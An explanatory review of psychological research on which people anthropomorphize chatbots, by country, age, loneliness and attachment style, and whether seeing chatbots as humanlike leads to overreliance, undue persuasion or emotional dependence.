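# Who anthropomorphizes chatbots, and does it predict harmful reliance?

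## What does it mean to anthropomorphize a chatbot, and what is harmful reliance?

Anthropomorphism is the attribution of human qualities, such as feelings, intentions or consciousness, to something that is not human. People anthropomorphize gods, pets, cars, the weather and, more recently, chatbots. A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Current ones such as ChatGPT run on large language models (LLMs), systems that learn from huge amounts of text to predict which word comes next. Some companies sell companion chatbots, such as Replika, which are meant for friendship, romance or emotional support.

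Many users attribute understanding, feelings or friendship to chatbots. Many researchers and lawmakers worry about these users in particular, fearing that people who see a chatbot as a kind of person will believe it too readily and rely on it too much. This is a causal claim, and most of its terms have more than one meaning.

### Design, manners, belief and affection

Psychologists use the word "anthropomorphism" a little more narrowly than most people do. *Making Meaning by Seeing Human* (Waytz, 2013) describes it as essentially attributing higher mental states, such as beliefs, desires and feelings, to nonhumans. The review *Different models of anthropomorphism across cultures and ontological limits in current frameworks* distinguishes this "mental" kind from a "physical" kind, which depends on how closely a thing's shape resembles a human body. Most chatbots have no body, so people who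 anthropomorphize them are nearly always doing so in the mental sense.

Discussions of chatbots use "anthropomorphism" to mean four different things: humanlike design, social behavior toward the chatbot (such as politeness), the belief that it has a mind, and affection for it. Humanlike design consists of product features such as a name, a voice, the pronoun "I", or a typed "I'm so sorry to hear that". A chatbot can have all of these features and still not affect a particular user. The other three are things the user does, thinks, or feels. Affection doesn't require belief in a mind, since people grow fond of old cars without believing that the cars are aware of it. A user can also believe that a chatbot has a mind and dislike it.

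Whether someone counts as anthropomorphizing a chatbot depends on what researchers measure. Suppose Maria types "thank you" whenever a chatbot repairs a formula in her spreadsheet, though she would find it absurd to think the program was pleased. Daniel never thanks it, but he hesitates to close the window at night because he believes the chatbot suffers when he leaves. A researcher who counted polite phrases would identify Maria and miss Daniel, the only one with the belief that worries people. Asking them whether the chatbot has feelings would identify Daniel instead.

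Daniel's case resembles a well-known one from 2022, when a Google engineer claimed that LaMDA, the company's internal conversational system, was sentient because it seemed able to discuss emotions, morality and its own awareness. Google and the scientific community rejected the claim. The review *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* (2026) cites the episode as evidence that technical expertise does not protect a person from mistaking fluent talk for consciousness.

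Manners and belief are harder to tell apart than Maria and Daniel make it seem. Airenti (2018), in *The Development of Anthropomorphism in Interaction*, argues that anthropomorphism arises when a thing takes the place a human partner would normally have in an exchange. On this account it doesn't rest on beliefs, so adults can anthropomorphize objects they know to be mindless. *The Embodied Hijack* (2026) offers some support from the chatbot era, citing a systematic review in which users regularly ascribed beliefs and goals to artificial systems while acknowledging that the systems had none. People answering a survey may therefore be stating a conviction or just using a convenient way of talking. Two studies of "anthropomorphism" can disagree because one measured how people talk and the other measured what they believe.

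### Experience and intelligence

Crediting something with a mind involves more than one judgement. In *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) showed people pictures and short descriptions of various characters and had them compare the characters on 18 mental capacities. According to Science News' *Two dimensions of mind perception*, 2,399 people took part online, making judgements such as which of two characters was better able to feel something. The psychologists then used factor analysis, a statistical method that groups capacities whose ratings rise and fall together, and found two groups, experience and agency. Experience included hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, rage, desire, personality, consciousness, pride, embarrassment and joy. Agency included self-control, morality, memory, the recognition of emotion, planning, communication and thought. Experience accounted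 for 88 percent of the variance in the ratings and agency for 8 percent.

Later researchers have found different sets of dimensions. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) report in *Portraying Large Language Models as Machines, Tools, or Companions* that one team found three (body, heart and mind) across many kinds of entity, while a study of ChatGPT found only two, experience and intelligence. In their own survey, they asked 470 American adults with little or no knowledge of AI to rate how capable LLMs are of 40 things, from 1 (not at all capable) to 7 (highly capable). The items about feeling included "getting hungry", "experiencing pleasure" and "feeling love", and those about thinking included "remembering things", "working toward a goal" and "having intelligence".

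Capacities in the mind group averaged 4.68, those in the heart group (mostly social and moral emotions) 2.63, and those in the body group 1.66. Laypeople thus attributed a good deal of thinking to an LLM but almost no bodily states such as hunger. Whether a study finds that users anthropomorphize chatbots therefore depends heavily on which items the researcher adds up. Some high ratings are also correct, since an LLM can do computations. For this reason, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) separate experience from intelligence when they study trust in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*. Taking a program's advice because it seems to reason well is different from taking it because it seems to care.

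### A general tendency and a rating of one chatbot

Some people see minds in more things than others do. The standard measure of this tendency is the Individual Differences in Anthropomorphism Questionnaire (IDAQ), which Waytz, Cacioppo and Epley introduced in *Who Sees Human?* (2010). Its 15 items, printed in full in the HRI Scale Database's *Individual Differences in Anthropomorphism Questionnaire (IDAQ)* (2025), form two subscales. One has five items about animals ("To what extent do cows have intentions?"). The other has five about technology ("To what extent does the average computer have a mind of its own?") and five about nature, including mountains, trees and the wind. Waytz, Cacioppo and Epley treat the score as a measure of a stable trait, and they report that it predicts how much moral concern people extend to an agent and how much trust and responsibility they place on it.

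None of the 15 items mentions a machine that can hold a conversation. A low score on the instrument also may not show how someone feels about a chatbot. Asked how far the ocean has consciousness, a literal-minded person answers "not at all", and so does a person who finds the question silly, whatever either of them feels about Replika.

A rating of one chatbot is a different sort of measurement, and it can change quickly. Chen and colleagues randomly assigned participants to watch one of three videos, each under five minutes long, or no video, before giving their ratings. One video presented LLMs as machines that predict words, another as useful tools, and the third as companions who resemble "a close friend". Across all 40 capacities, the companion group's ratings averaged 3.37 on a seven-point scale, against 2.89 for people who saw no video. That difference is modest, but a stable trait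 should hardly shift at all in five minutes. A weak link between IDAQ scores and dependence on a particular chatbot therefore would not show that seeing that chatbot as humanlike is harmless, nor can findings about ratings of one chatbot be assumed to hold for IDAQ scores.

### The three-factor theory

In the eighteenth century, David Hume described a universal tendency to conceive of all beings as like ourselves. Waytz credits Hume with identifying its triggers (ignorance of causes and anxiety about the future) but thinks he overstated how indiscriminately people do it. The leading modern account, *On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007), names three factors that make people anthropomorphize more at some times than at others.

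One factor is knowledge about humans, which the theory calls "elicited agent knowledge". People know best what it is like to be a person, so they reason from that when they meet something unfamiliar, especially if it resembles a person in some respect. Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me*, a plain-language account of Epley's work, gives eyes and a voice as typical triggers. The theory predicts that names, voices and fluent first-person speech will lead people to anthropomorphize chatbots more. It also implies that people who have a better explanation, such as some understanding of how an LLM produces text, will anthropomorphize them less.

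The evidence so far offers little support for that second prediction. The group that watched the video on word prediction averaged 2.80, only slightly below the 2.89 of those who watched nothing. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* also cites survey work in which Americans who were more familiar with AI systems attributed more consciousness to LLMs. Neither result refutes the theory, because a short video doesn't make someone an expert, and people can become familiar with chatbots through daily use without learning how they work.

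The next factor is effectance motivation, the wish to understand, predict and control one's surroundings. In a classic 1944 study, the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 30 people an animation of moving shapes, and all but one described a human drama. Heider's explanation was that the film seems chaotic when viewers see only movement, but makes sense once they attribute motives to the shapes. Applied to chatbots, this predicts that a program that behaves erratically, such as by refusing a request it fulfilled the day before, should seem to have more of a mind than a dependable one. Users who badly want control should be the most inclined to see a mind in it. Experiments with gadgets and robots point this way, though a chatbot already comes with a humanlike explanation for its behavior.

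The remaining factor is sociality motivation, the desire for contact and affiliation. People who lack human company should be more inclined to find it in a machine, and the same person should be more inclined to do so on a lonely evening than on a busy afternoon. Fabes, Martin and Costanzo (2026), in *The User-In-Context Framework*, cite a correlation between loneliness and anthropomorphism of chatbots. This correlation tests the idea only indirectly, because loneliness is the sense that one's relationships fall short of what one wants, and a person can feel that for years without wanting company at a given moment.

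A designer has a good deal of control over the knowledge factor, some over effectance (by making the program more or less predictable), and very little over how much company a user has. These three factors explain why people anthropomorphize, but not what happens afterwards. In *Social Cognition Unbound*, the same three psychologists, Waytz, Epley and Cacioppo (2010), argue that perceiving an agent as humanlike affects whether it can exert social influence at all. If they are right, Daniel should be easier to persuade than Maria.

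### Computers as social actors

Older research gives a reason to doubt that Daniel's belief makes any difference. In the 1990s, Byron Reeves, Clifford Nass and colleagues at Stanford ran a long series of experiments in which people applied social rules to machines. Researchers call the resulting claim "computers are social actors", or CASA.

The best-known experiment tested whether people are polite to computers. A computer taught each participant some facts, gave a test, and then praised its own teaching. Some participants rated the computer's performance on that same machine, and others on an identical machine in another room. People tend to be more flattering about someone when that person asks for their opinion than when a third party does. The participants did the same with the computers, giving an average rating of 5.6 on the machine that had taught them and 4.5 on the other.

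In *The Media Equation*, Reeves and Nass (1996) concluded from this and some three dozen other studies that everyone, including experts, responds socially to media. People do so automatically, even when the technology is crude and even while denying it. Reeves and Nass added that true anthropomorphism, the mistaken belief that an object is human, is rare and unrelated to this effect. On this view, Maria's "thank you" is normal, and a survey about beliefs will miss most of these social responses.

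The politeness result has not replicated well. The original study had ten people in each condition. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated it from the original scripts with 132 participants in the Netherlands and found average ratings of 5.7 on both machines. The original effect was large, and a sample of that size would very probably have detected even a medium-sized one. FORRT's *Are People Polite to Computers?*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, lists one other attempt, a 2020 study with robots, and marks it as failed.

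Heyselaar argues that people respond socially to machines that are new to them and stop as the machines become ordinary, and she expects the same to happen with chatbots. Other studies have had mixed results, but they give her some support, since researchers found social responses to a talking navigation system in 2005 and to a lost robot in 2016. However, her explanation requires treating a text chatbot from 2003 as no longer novel, which looks like a classification made after the fact. It is also possible that the 1994 study, with ten people per group, overestimated the effect and that nothing has faded. Results from a desktop computer that calls itself "this computer" and avoids any hint of a self are also weak evidence about programs that chat, joke and remember. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions*, a near-replication of a 2019 study, is more relevant to those programs. It found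 that a conversational, humanlike tone in a chatbot's messages still increased "social presence", roughly the sense of dealing with someone, though the effects were generally smaller than in the original.

So people do sometimes react socially to machines in which they see no mind. "Everyone, automatically" was too strong.

### Three forms of harmful reliance

Most reliance on a chatbot is harmless, and much of it is sensible. The term "harmful reliance" covers three ways that relying on a chatbot goes wrong.

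Overreliance means following a system's output when it is wrong, or when one's own judgement would be better. For example, a woman whose pharmacist has warned her not to combine ibuprofen with her blood thinner asks a chatbot, reads that it should be fine, and takes the tablet. Automation researchers have long called this "misuse", and Fabes and colleagues point out that the same literature pairs it with "disuse", which means rejecting a system that would have helped. A measure that makes people less likely to follow bad advice may also lead them to ignore good advice.

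A person is unduly susceptible to persuasion when their views change more than the reasons justify. For example, an undecided voter might discuss a housing measure with a chatbot for twenty minutes and come away firmly opposed. He can't repeat any of its arguments, but he remembers feeling understood. If a sound point about rents had changed his mind, the persuasion would not have been undue.

Emotional dependence means relying on a chatbot to manage one's feelings so much that one is distressed without it, cannot control one's use, or neglects other people. For example, a student might open her companion app after every quarrel, try to stop and fail, cancel on friends to talk to it, and grieve when an update changes how it behaves. Using a chatbot for long hours is not by itself emotional dependence.

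Some of the three are easier to study than others. For overreliance, researchers can plant wrong answers and count how many people accept them. For persuasion, they can measure opinions before and after a conversation, but they must then argue about which changes were undue. Research on emotional dependence relies mostly on questionnaires, which have their own flaws. A person can also have one of these problems without the others. For example, the student may never ask her companion a factual question, and the woman with the ibuprofen may feel nothing for the chatbot.

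### The causal chain

Put together, the fear amounts to a chain with three links:

user trait or design cue → anthropomorphism → reliance → harm

A person who is lonely, or whose chatbot has a warm voice, may come to see the program as someone who understands them. As a result, they may trust and need it more than they should, and this may harm them. Each step is plausible, but most of the available evidence consists of correlations between one step and the next, which don't establish the whole sequence.

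Loneliness can correlate with anthropomorphism, and anthropomorphism with reliance, without loneliness correlating with reliance. Suppose the first two correlations are both 0.4, which would be respectable in psychology. The correlation between loneliness and reliance could then lie anywhere from −0.68 to 1. (For correlations *a* and *b*, the limits are *ab* ± √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)).) With two positive correlations, the third is guaranteed to be positive only when *a*² + *b*² exceeds 1, which for equal correlations means above about 0.71 each. Even if loneliness leads to reliance, the link may be weak. If it does so only through anthropomorphism, and the effects are simple and linear, the correlations multiply to give 0.16. A third link of 0.4, from reliance to harm, would lower this to 0.064, so loneliness would account for less than half a percent of the variation in harm.

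It is also hard to establish whether anthropomorphism leads to reliance or results from it. Someone who talks to a chatbot every night for months may come to see it as a person because he depends on it. Fabes and colleagues stress that a chatbot with memory changes along with its user, so that by the five-hundredth conversation a person is responding to a program that his earlier conversations helped to shape. A survey taken at that point cannot show whether the anthropomorphism or the reliance came first. A third factor, such as living alone, may also produce both, by giving someone more reason to imagine company and more hours to spend on an app. The two would then correlate even if neither affected the other.

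Humanlike design may also cause reliance directly, without making users believe that the chatbot has a mind. If Reeves and Nass were even partly right, a warm voice can make people compliant even while they sincerely deny that it has one. Changing the voice might then reduce reliance a lot, even though persuading users that the chatbot feels nothing would do little. The last link in the chain, from reliance to harm, is also open to doubt, since Fabes and colleagues cite a study in which attachment to chatbots went with greater well-being as well as with a less clear sense of self.

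Randomly assigning people to different versions of a chatbot can show whether the version affects how much they rely on it. But a friendlier version usually differs in other ways too; it may write longer answers or sound more competent. To isolate the effect of anthropomorphism, a researcher would have to change what people believe about the chatbot while keeping its output identical, then count how often each group follows its wrong advice.

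## How does seeing chatbots as humanlike vary by country and age?

Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) compared countries in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* by having 1,100 people talk to the same chatbot and then rate it. A survey company recruited 200 people in the United States and 100 each in Germany, South Korea, Japan, India, Nigeria, Indonesia, Egypt, Mexico and Brazil, aiming for nationally representative samples. Between August and October 2024, each person chatted with OpenAI's GPT-4o in their own language for four to five minutes about everyday subjects such as food. Participants knew they were talking to a chatbot, and the researchers had instructed it not to claim to be human or to have a body or emotions.

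Participants then rated the chatbot on ten attributes, each on a five-point scale, such as from "completely machine-like" to "completely humanlike". Almost 68% chose one of the two points on the humanlike side, and 25% chose the machine-like side. More rated the chatbot as intelligent (90%), empathetic (78%) or conscious (75%).

These percentages describe the sample, not chatbot users worldwide, because Nigeria and Japan are given equal weight. The researchers also excluded 481 people who failed attention checks, gave unusable answers or did not meet the survey company's standards. Still, the figures are high for a short conversation about food with a chatbot whose replies included no claims of having feelings.

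Oddly, more people rated the chatbot as conscious than as humanlike. "Conscious" can mean having feelings and experiences, but it can also mean being alert or aware of what is going on. The 75% could include someone who thinks their chatbot feels nothing but chose a 4 because it kept track of their questions, as well as someone who chose a 4 because they think their chatbot suffers when they leave.

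### Ratings and open answers

The same participants described in their own words what had made them feel that they were or were not talking to a human. The researchers drew up a list of themes from a sample of these answers and from earlier theory, then used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to label all the answers. Participants mentioned conversation flow in 32.1% of responses, the chatbot's grasp of their perspective in 24.4%, response speed in 22.5% and authenticity in 18.4%. They mentioned intelligence (8.8%) and empathy (5.5%) less often. Fewer than 0.5%, or at most five people, mentioned consciousness, although about 825 had rated the chatbot as conscious.

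Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that asking people directly whether chatbots have such traits may prompt them to agree. Someone who has never wondered whether a chatbot is conscious can still pick a point on a scale, and that answer looks the same as one from someone who is firmly convinced. The 75% is therefore a poor estimate of how many people hold Daniel's belief.

The open answers don't show that the belief is rare, though. Participants were explaining what gave them an impression, and nobody can observe consciousness directly, so even Daniel might have written that the replies flowed naturally.

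People do bring up minds when asked more directly about personhood. In *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models*, Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2026) asked Americans whether a question-answering system was "like a real person", and why. They coded 400 replies from people who had rated the system especially high or low on humanlike qualities. Conversational style was again the most common theme, with 198 replies, but 106 were based on fixed beliefs about what technology can or cannot be, such as whether it could have a mind, emotions or morals.

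The theme percentages from the ten-country study are also rough. Two human coders often disagreed about which themes an answer contained, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.28 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Gemini's labels matched theirs only moderately well. A complaint that the chatbot replied too fast to be human also counted as a mention of response speed. Errors like these are still unlikely to have hidden hundreds of references to consciousness.

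### Differences between countries

The ten countries fell into two groups. On the five-point humanlike scale, participants in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil averaged 3.98, and those in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea averaged 3.29, both above the midpoint of 3. The gap is just over half a standard deviation, so many Germans gave higher ratings than many Brazilians.

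The researchers noticed these groups in the data and had not predicted them. Sorting countries by score guarantees some gap between top and bottom, so the exact size of this gap deserves little weight. The researchers also tested whether ratings rose with a country's cultural distance from the United States, a measure of how much its people's values and beliefs differ from Americans'. The correlation was 0.52, but with only ten countries it was not statistically significant (p = 0.127).

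Income would separate the two groups about as well as culture does, since the four countries with lower ratings are all rich. Survey habits might also separate them. People in some countries choose the ends of rating scales more readily than people in others, and comparing average ratings can't distinguish that habit from a real difference in how humanlike the chatbot seemed. Preferences may differ too. Overall, 76.2% of participants said they would prefer a more humanlike system than the one they had just used, and this preference was stronger in countries culturally further from the United States.

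Japan's low rating is the most surprising. According to a common theory, Shinto and Buddhist traditions, which don't separate people sharply from the rest of nature, make East Asians more willing to see minds in machines. *East Asians more open to chatbot companionship than Westerners* (Setionago, 2025) describes two surveys, published in the *Journal of Cross-Cultural Psychology*, that seem to support this. One was of 675 students of East Asian or European descent at a Canadian university, and the other was of 984 adults in China, Japan and the United States.

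In both surveys, East Asian participants expected to enjoy a conversation with a chatbot more than Western participants did. Chinese adults expected to enjoy it more than a conversation with a stranger, while Americans preferred the stranger. Chinese and Japanese adults also scored higher than Americans on a questionnaire about seeing human qualities in technology. These scores statistically accounted for part of the difference in expected enjoyment, but the analysis can't show whether people first saw human qualities in technology or first expected to enjoy talking to a chatbot.

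The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Attitudes were most favorable in China, which is missing from the ten-country study because people there could not access the model. Survey participants answered questions about technology in general and about imagined conversations, whereas participants in the ten-country study answered questions about a chatbot they had just used. For example, a Japanese participant could readily see human qualities in machines and still find GPT-4o stilted in Japanese.

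The Japanese adults in the surveys had some reservations about chatbots. When they read about someone who had bonded with a conversation partner, they approved less if the partner was a chatbot than if it was a human, and the difference was about as large as among Americans. In a later experiment by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, some Japanese participants reacted badly to a more humanlike design. The researchers suggest that familiarity with humanlike machines may have raised these participants' expectations, which is plausible but untested.

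The claim that East Asians anthropomorphize chatbots more is therefore too broad. In the only one of these studies where people talked to a chatbot, Japan and South Korea were in the same group as Germany and the United States.

### Differences between adults of different ages

In the ten-country study, humanlike ratings rose with age and then fell. The researchers fitted a curve in which age adds 0.058 × age − 0.0006 × age² to the rating. The curve peaks at about age 48, but because the published figures are rounded, the peak could be anywhere from the mid-forties to the early fifties. The predicted rating is about half a point lower for a 20-year-old than for a 48-year-old, and about a quarter of a point lower for a 70-year-old.

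Cohn and colleagues compared four American generations using data from an experiment that *Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn, 2024) had already described. The 1,485 participants clicked to submit 20 prewritten questions about health, medication, careers, travel and cooking, and received accurate, prewritten answers, rather than holding a conversation. Afterwards they rated the system on five scales, including machine-like to human-like and unconscious to conscious. The researchers combined these ratings into a score out of 25.

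| Generation | Age | Difference from the average score |
|---|---|---|
| Gen Z | 18–26 | 1.14 lower |
| Millennials | 27–42 | 0.46 higher |
| Gen X | 43–57 | no significant difference |
| Baby Boomers | 58–77 | 0.47 higher |

The main difference is between Gen Z and everyone else. That difference and the Boomers' higher score remained after the researchers adjusted for education, race, ethnicity and gender, but the Millennials' difference was no longer significant. Among the five separate ratings, the only age difference that remained after adjustment was that Gen Z rated the system as less conscious.

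Both studies found the lowest ratings among young adults. They seem to disagree about older people, since ratings fall after about age 48 on one study's curve and Boomers scored above average in the other. But the evidence that people anthropomorphize chatbots less as they grow old is weak. This kind of curve has to fall on one side if it rises on the other, so it would show a decline even if everyone over 30 gave similar ratings and only young adults gave lower ones. Some of the decline may also reflect country rather than age, unless the analysis adjusted for that, because Germany, Japan and South Korea have old populations and gave low ratings.

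It isn't clear why young adults gave lower ratings. They may give higher ratings as they age, or they may stay skeptical because they grew up with the technology. A survey at one point in time can't separate these explanations. Cohn and colleagues tested whether generation or exact age fitted the ratings better, but the results were inconclusive. Generation fitted the combined score slightly better, while exact age fitted the human-like and lifelike ratings better. Both datasets date from 2024 or earlier, when the oldest members of Gen Z were in their mid-twenties and chatbots were much less capable.

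Age groups that see a chatbot as more humanlike do not necessarily trust its answers more. Gen Z participants, who rated the system as less humanlike, also rated it as less trustworthy and its answers as less accurate, although all of the answers were correct. But Boomers saw the system as more humanlike than average and still rated its answers as less accurate than average. Older participants were also more likely to say they would check answers about health and medication elsewhere.

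### Gender and previous use

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found no significant difference in humanlike ratings between men and women, or between people who had used AI a lot and those who had used it little. With 1,100 participants, they would probably have detected a large difference but could have missed a small one.

By contrast, *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (Jayathilake and Ma, 2026) cites a study of text conversations by Göbel and colleagues in which more frequent chatbot users perceived chatbots as more humanlike. Earlier survey work also linked familiarity with AI to attributing more consciousness to LLMs. Neither result shows whether the use or the anthropomorphism came first. "Previous use" may also be too crude a category, since it groups people who write code with a chatbot every day with people who confide in one just as often.

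### Children

Evidence on children is limited. Jayathilake and Ma reviewed 35 studies of children using LLM chatbots, published between 2022 and 2025. Only three were purely quantitative, most involved one session or a few short ones, and few included children under 6. The studies describe children treating chatbots as teachers, playmates, friends and occasionally parental figures. Some children treated a chatbot socially while knowing that it was a machine. Studies of this kind don't show how common these reactions are.

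In *Young children's anthropomorphism of an AI chatbot* (Kim, Chin and colleagues, 2025), 23 American children aged 5 and 6 made up stories with Fluffo, an animated red panda that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. The children then answered yes-or-no questions about what Fluffo and their own parent could do. Out of five points in each category, Fluffo averaged 4.44 for knowing and learning, 4.00 for perceiving and 3.57 for emotions. Parents averaged between 4.57 and 4.95 in every category. Children who attributed more of these abilities to Fluffo did not take more turns in conversation with it, though with so few children, the study could have detected only a fairly strong link.

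In *Children's susceptibility to content generated by artificial intelligence*, Langer, Martinez and colleagues (2026) introduced 37 American children aged 6 to 10 to "SmartBot", a program that wrote texts and made pictures. Thirty-five said it was not alive and only eight said it had feelings, but about half said it could think for itself. These children separated thinking from feeling, as did the adults surveyed by Chen and colleagues.

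The researchers also report that children attributed about as much agency (choosing, deciding and thinking) to SmartBot as to a human teacher, Ms. Shelby. But children said yes to only 43% of the agency questions about SmartBot and 46% of those about the teacher. They also said yes to only 54% of the questions about whether the teacher was alive, had feelings, could take offense or had friends. Real teachers have all of these qualities, so the children may have been judging a character in a story, or may not have understood the questions.

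Children in the Fluffo study attributed more emotion to the machine than those in the SmartBot study. The Fluffo children were younger, which could explain the difference, but Fluffo also had a face, greeted each child by name and chatted about its favorite food, while SmartBot produced text and pictures on request. Neither team found a link with age among its participants. Langer and colleagues observed a correlation of −0.19, but with 37 children, their data are compatible with anything from a slight rise with age to a substantial fall. Earlier research on robots and voice assistants found that younger children attribute more to them.

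### Interviews about children and heavy users

Sherry Turkle, a psychologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), argues that using AI interferes with how children learn to tell people from objects. Kitson (2026) reports in *Chatbots blurring lines between humans and software, researchers warn* that the evidence includes interviews with parents whose children are convinced there is a person inside the computer or phone.

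Such interviews can uncover cases that a short experiment would miss, but they can't show how many children have this belief or whether chatbots caused it. The SmartBot results suggest that the belief is uncommon at ages 6 to 10, at least among the study's mostly well-off American families. They don't test Turkle's claim about the effects of use, because every parent in that study said their child had never used generative AI.

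Turkle also objects to chatbots that call themselves "I", and *Artificial Intimacy* (Cooperman, 2026) quotes her as calling this a deception whenever a program does it. In the experiment with four generations, half the participants saw answers that began "Here's what I found" and half saw "Here's what the system found". The wording made no difference to how humanlike the system seemed, at any age. Participants may have stopped noticing a phrase they saw 20 times, and a chatbot that talks about itself throughout a conversation could well have more effect. Turkle's objection is also partly that the wording is dishonest, whether or not it fools anyone.

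Adults who use chatbots heavily "don't fare much better" than children, according to MIT's announcement of Turkle's new book, which Kitson quotes. The ten-country study doesn't support this, since people who had used AI a lot rated the chatbot no more humanlike than others did. But participants gave those ratings after a few minutes of small talk with an unfamiliar chatbot. Someone who has confided in the same companion for a year might rate it very differently.

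## Are lonely people more likely to see a chatbot as humanlike?

The three-factor theory predicts that people who lack human company will be more likely to see human qualities in other things. The best-known evidence comes from *Creating Social Connection Through Inferential Reproduction* (Epley, Akalis, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2008), which reports three studies linking loneliness to anthropomorphism. These studies predate modern chatbots and concern alarm clocks, pets and God. Later results have been mixed, partly because researchers have used the word "loneliness" for several different things.

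### The 2008 studies

In the first study, 20 people completed a loneliness questionnaire and learned about gadgets including Clocky, an alarm clock on wheels that its owner has to chase around the room, and Pillow Mate, a torso-shaped pillow that gives hugs. They rated each gadget on five human qualities, such as whether it "has a mind of its own". According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Psychology of Exile*, lonely people were much more likely than others to believe that pillows have emotions and clocks have intentions.

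With only 20 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be statistically significant. A study this small will usually miss a weak link, and any weak link it does detect will look strong. The direction of cause is also unclear, since treating clocks as pets may lead people to end up alone.

In the other two studies, the researchers tried to make people feel lonely. The Chicago Maroon, the University of Chicago's student newspaper, describes one in which they gave 99 students false forecasts, telling some that they would end up alone and others that they would have rewarding relationships. Those told they would end up alone reported stronger belief in supernatural beings. Live Science's *Loneliness Breeds Belief in Supernatural* covers the other, in which people watched film clips that evoked loneliness, fear or neither, then described pets and reported their supernatural beliefs. The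 loneliness clip had effects that the fear clip did not, so a bad mood by itself probably doesn't explain the results.

Neither experiment measured how people see machines. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) cites the false-forecast experiment as evidence that loneliness makes people ascribe more mind to AI agents, but that experiment measured belief in beings such as God. The Open Science Collaboration, a project that repeated 100 psychology studies, ran the forecast experiment again with 78 people and did not find good evidence of the effect.

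### Attachment anxiety

In *Reminders of Social Connection Can Attenuate Anthropomorphism*, Bartz, Tchalova and Fenerci (2016) also studied gadgets, with a larger sample of 178 people. They again found that lonelier people attributed more human qualities to the gadgets, but attachment anxiety predicted this more strongly than loneliness did.

The term "attachment anxiety" comes from attachment theory, which the psychiatrist John Bowlby developed to explain the bond between infants and their caregivers. *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions Among College Students* (2026) explains that researchers usually measure adult attachment on two scales, anxiety and avoidance. People high in attachment anxiety fear rejection and intensely want closeness, while people high in avoidance are uncomfortable with intimacy and keep their distance. Both groups are insecure about relationships, but only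 attachment anxiety predicted anthropomorphism. Bartz takes this to mean that people see human qualities in objects because they are actively looking for sources of support.

The study also included an experiment, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Thinking of Loved Ones Lessens Our Need to “Reconnect” Through Anthropomorphism*. Some participants thought about a person they trusted, listed six of that person's traits, imagined being together and wrote a few sentences about it. Others did the same for an acquaintance. Those who had thought about someone close then anthropomorphized the gadgets less.

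This experiment is better evidence of cause than the correlations are, and unlike the 2008 experiments, it concerns machines. But it had only two groups, so it is hard to tell whether thinking of a loved one lowered the ratings or thinking of an acquaintance raised them. Thinking for several minutes about someone who doesn't matter much to them could remind people that they lack closer relationships.

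### The Registered Report

The largest test of the loneliness correlation is Xiao, Elsherif and colleagues' *Insufficient evidence of a positive association between chronic loneliness and anthropomorphism* (2024). They asked 885 Americans about their loneliness and their views of the gadgets from the 2008 study, pets and supernatural beings, and found "weak-to-no" support for the original result.

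Their study was a Registered Report, so reviewers judged the plan before the researchers collected any data. If the plan is good enough, the editors commit to accepting the finished paper whatever the results, provided the researchers follow the plan. Ordinarily, editors see the results first and may prefer striking ones, which gives researchers a reason to try several analyses and report only the one with a striking result. *Are loneliness and free will beliefs associated with anthropomorphism?* (Chambers, 2022) describes the first round of review, in which one reviewer noted that the team planned to use a longer loneliness scale than the original three-item one. He asked for results from both versions, which would prevent the researchers from later reporting only the version with the more convenient results.

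Chambers (2024), in *Weak-to-no evidence for a positive link between loneliness and anthropomorphism*, confirms as editor that none of the data existed when he accepted the study's plan, and describes the result as broadly a non-replication. The study's sample of 885 would usually be large enough to detect a correlation as small as 0.1, so the study deserves more weight than the two earlier correlations, which came from 198 people in total.

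The study had a problem with its measures. *Reply to PCIRR S2 decision letter reviews #750* mentions "floor responses", meaning that many participants chose ratings at or near the bottom of the scale. If almost everyone says that an alarm clock has no free will at all, the ratings vary little, and any real link with loneliness will look weaker than it is. The original paper did not report average gadget ratings, so we can't check whether its participants gave higher ones.

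The different measures of anthropomorphism were also only weakly correlated. Someone who saw a mind in Clocky was not much more likely to see one in a pet or to believe in ghosts. The theory attributes all of these to the same need for company, but with correlations this weak, it makes little sense to add the measures together or substitute one for another. The researchers' main advice is to validate such measures before using them.

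They also kept the original gadgets, which had been on the market for years by then. They point out that critics can object to either choice, by calling old materials outdated or by saying that a study with new ones is no longer a replication. But floor responses can't be the whole explanation, because the ratings varied enough to show that participants who thought the gadgets were less controllable anthropomorphized them more.

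The Registered Report casts serious doubt on the original evidence about gadgets, but it doesn't settle whether lonely people are more likely to see chatbots as humanlike. The floor problem, where ratings are too low to show differences between people, almost disappears with chatbots, since most people in the ten-country study rated GPT-4o as humanlike.

### When feeling connected increases anthropomorphism

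Hedrih (2023), in *Social connectedness amplifies the tendency to attribute human traits to robots*, describes three experiments by Jianning Dang and Li Liu that suggest people see robots as more humanlike when they feel connected to others. In the first, 299 Chinese adults recalled times when they had felt connected to other people, times when they had felt disconnected, or neither. They then watched a short video of a man knocking over a robot and rated how much the robot could think, feel pain or have free will. The connected group gave the highest ratings. The disconnected group gave about the same ratings as the control group, although the theory that loneliness increases anthropomorphism predicts higher ones.

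This result may have reflected sympathy for a robot that had just been knocked over, because people who feel loved may be quicker to feel sorry for others. But in the second experiment, 200 people saw only pictures and descriptions of a robot receptionist and a companion robot. The results fit a model in which feeling connected made people more interested in interacting with robots, which led them to anthropomorphize the robots more.

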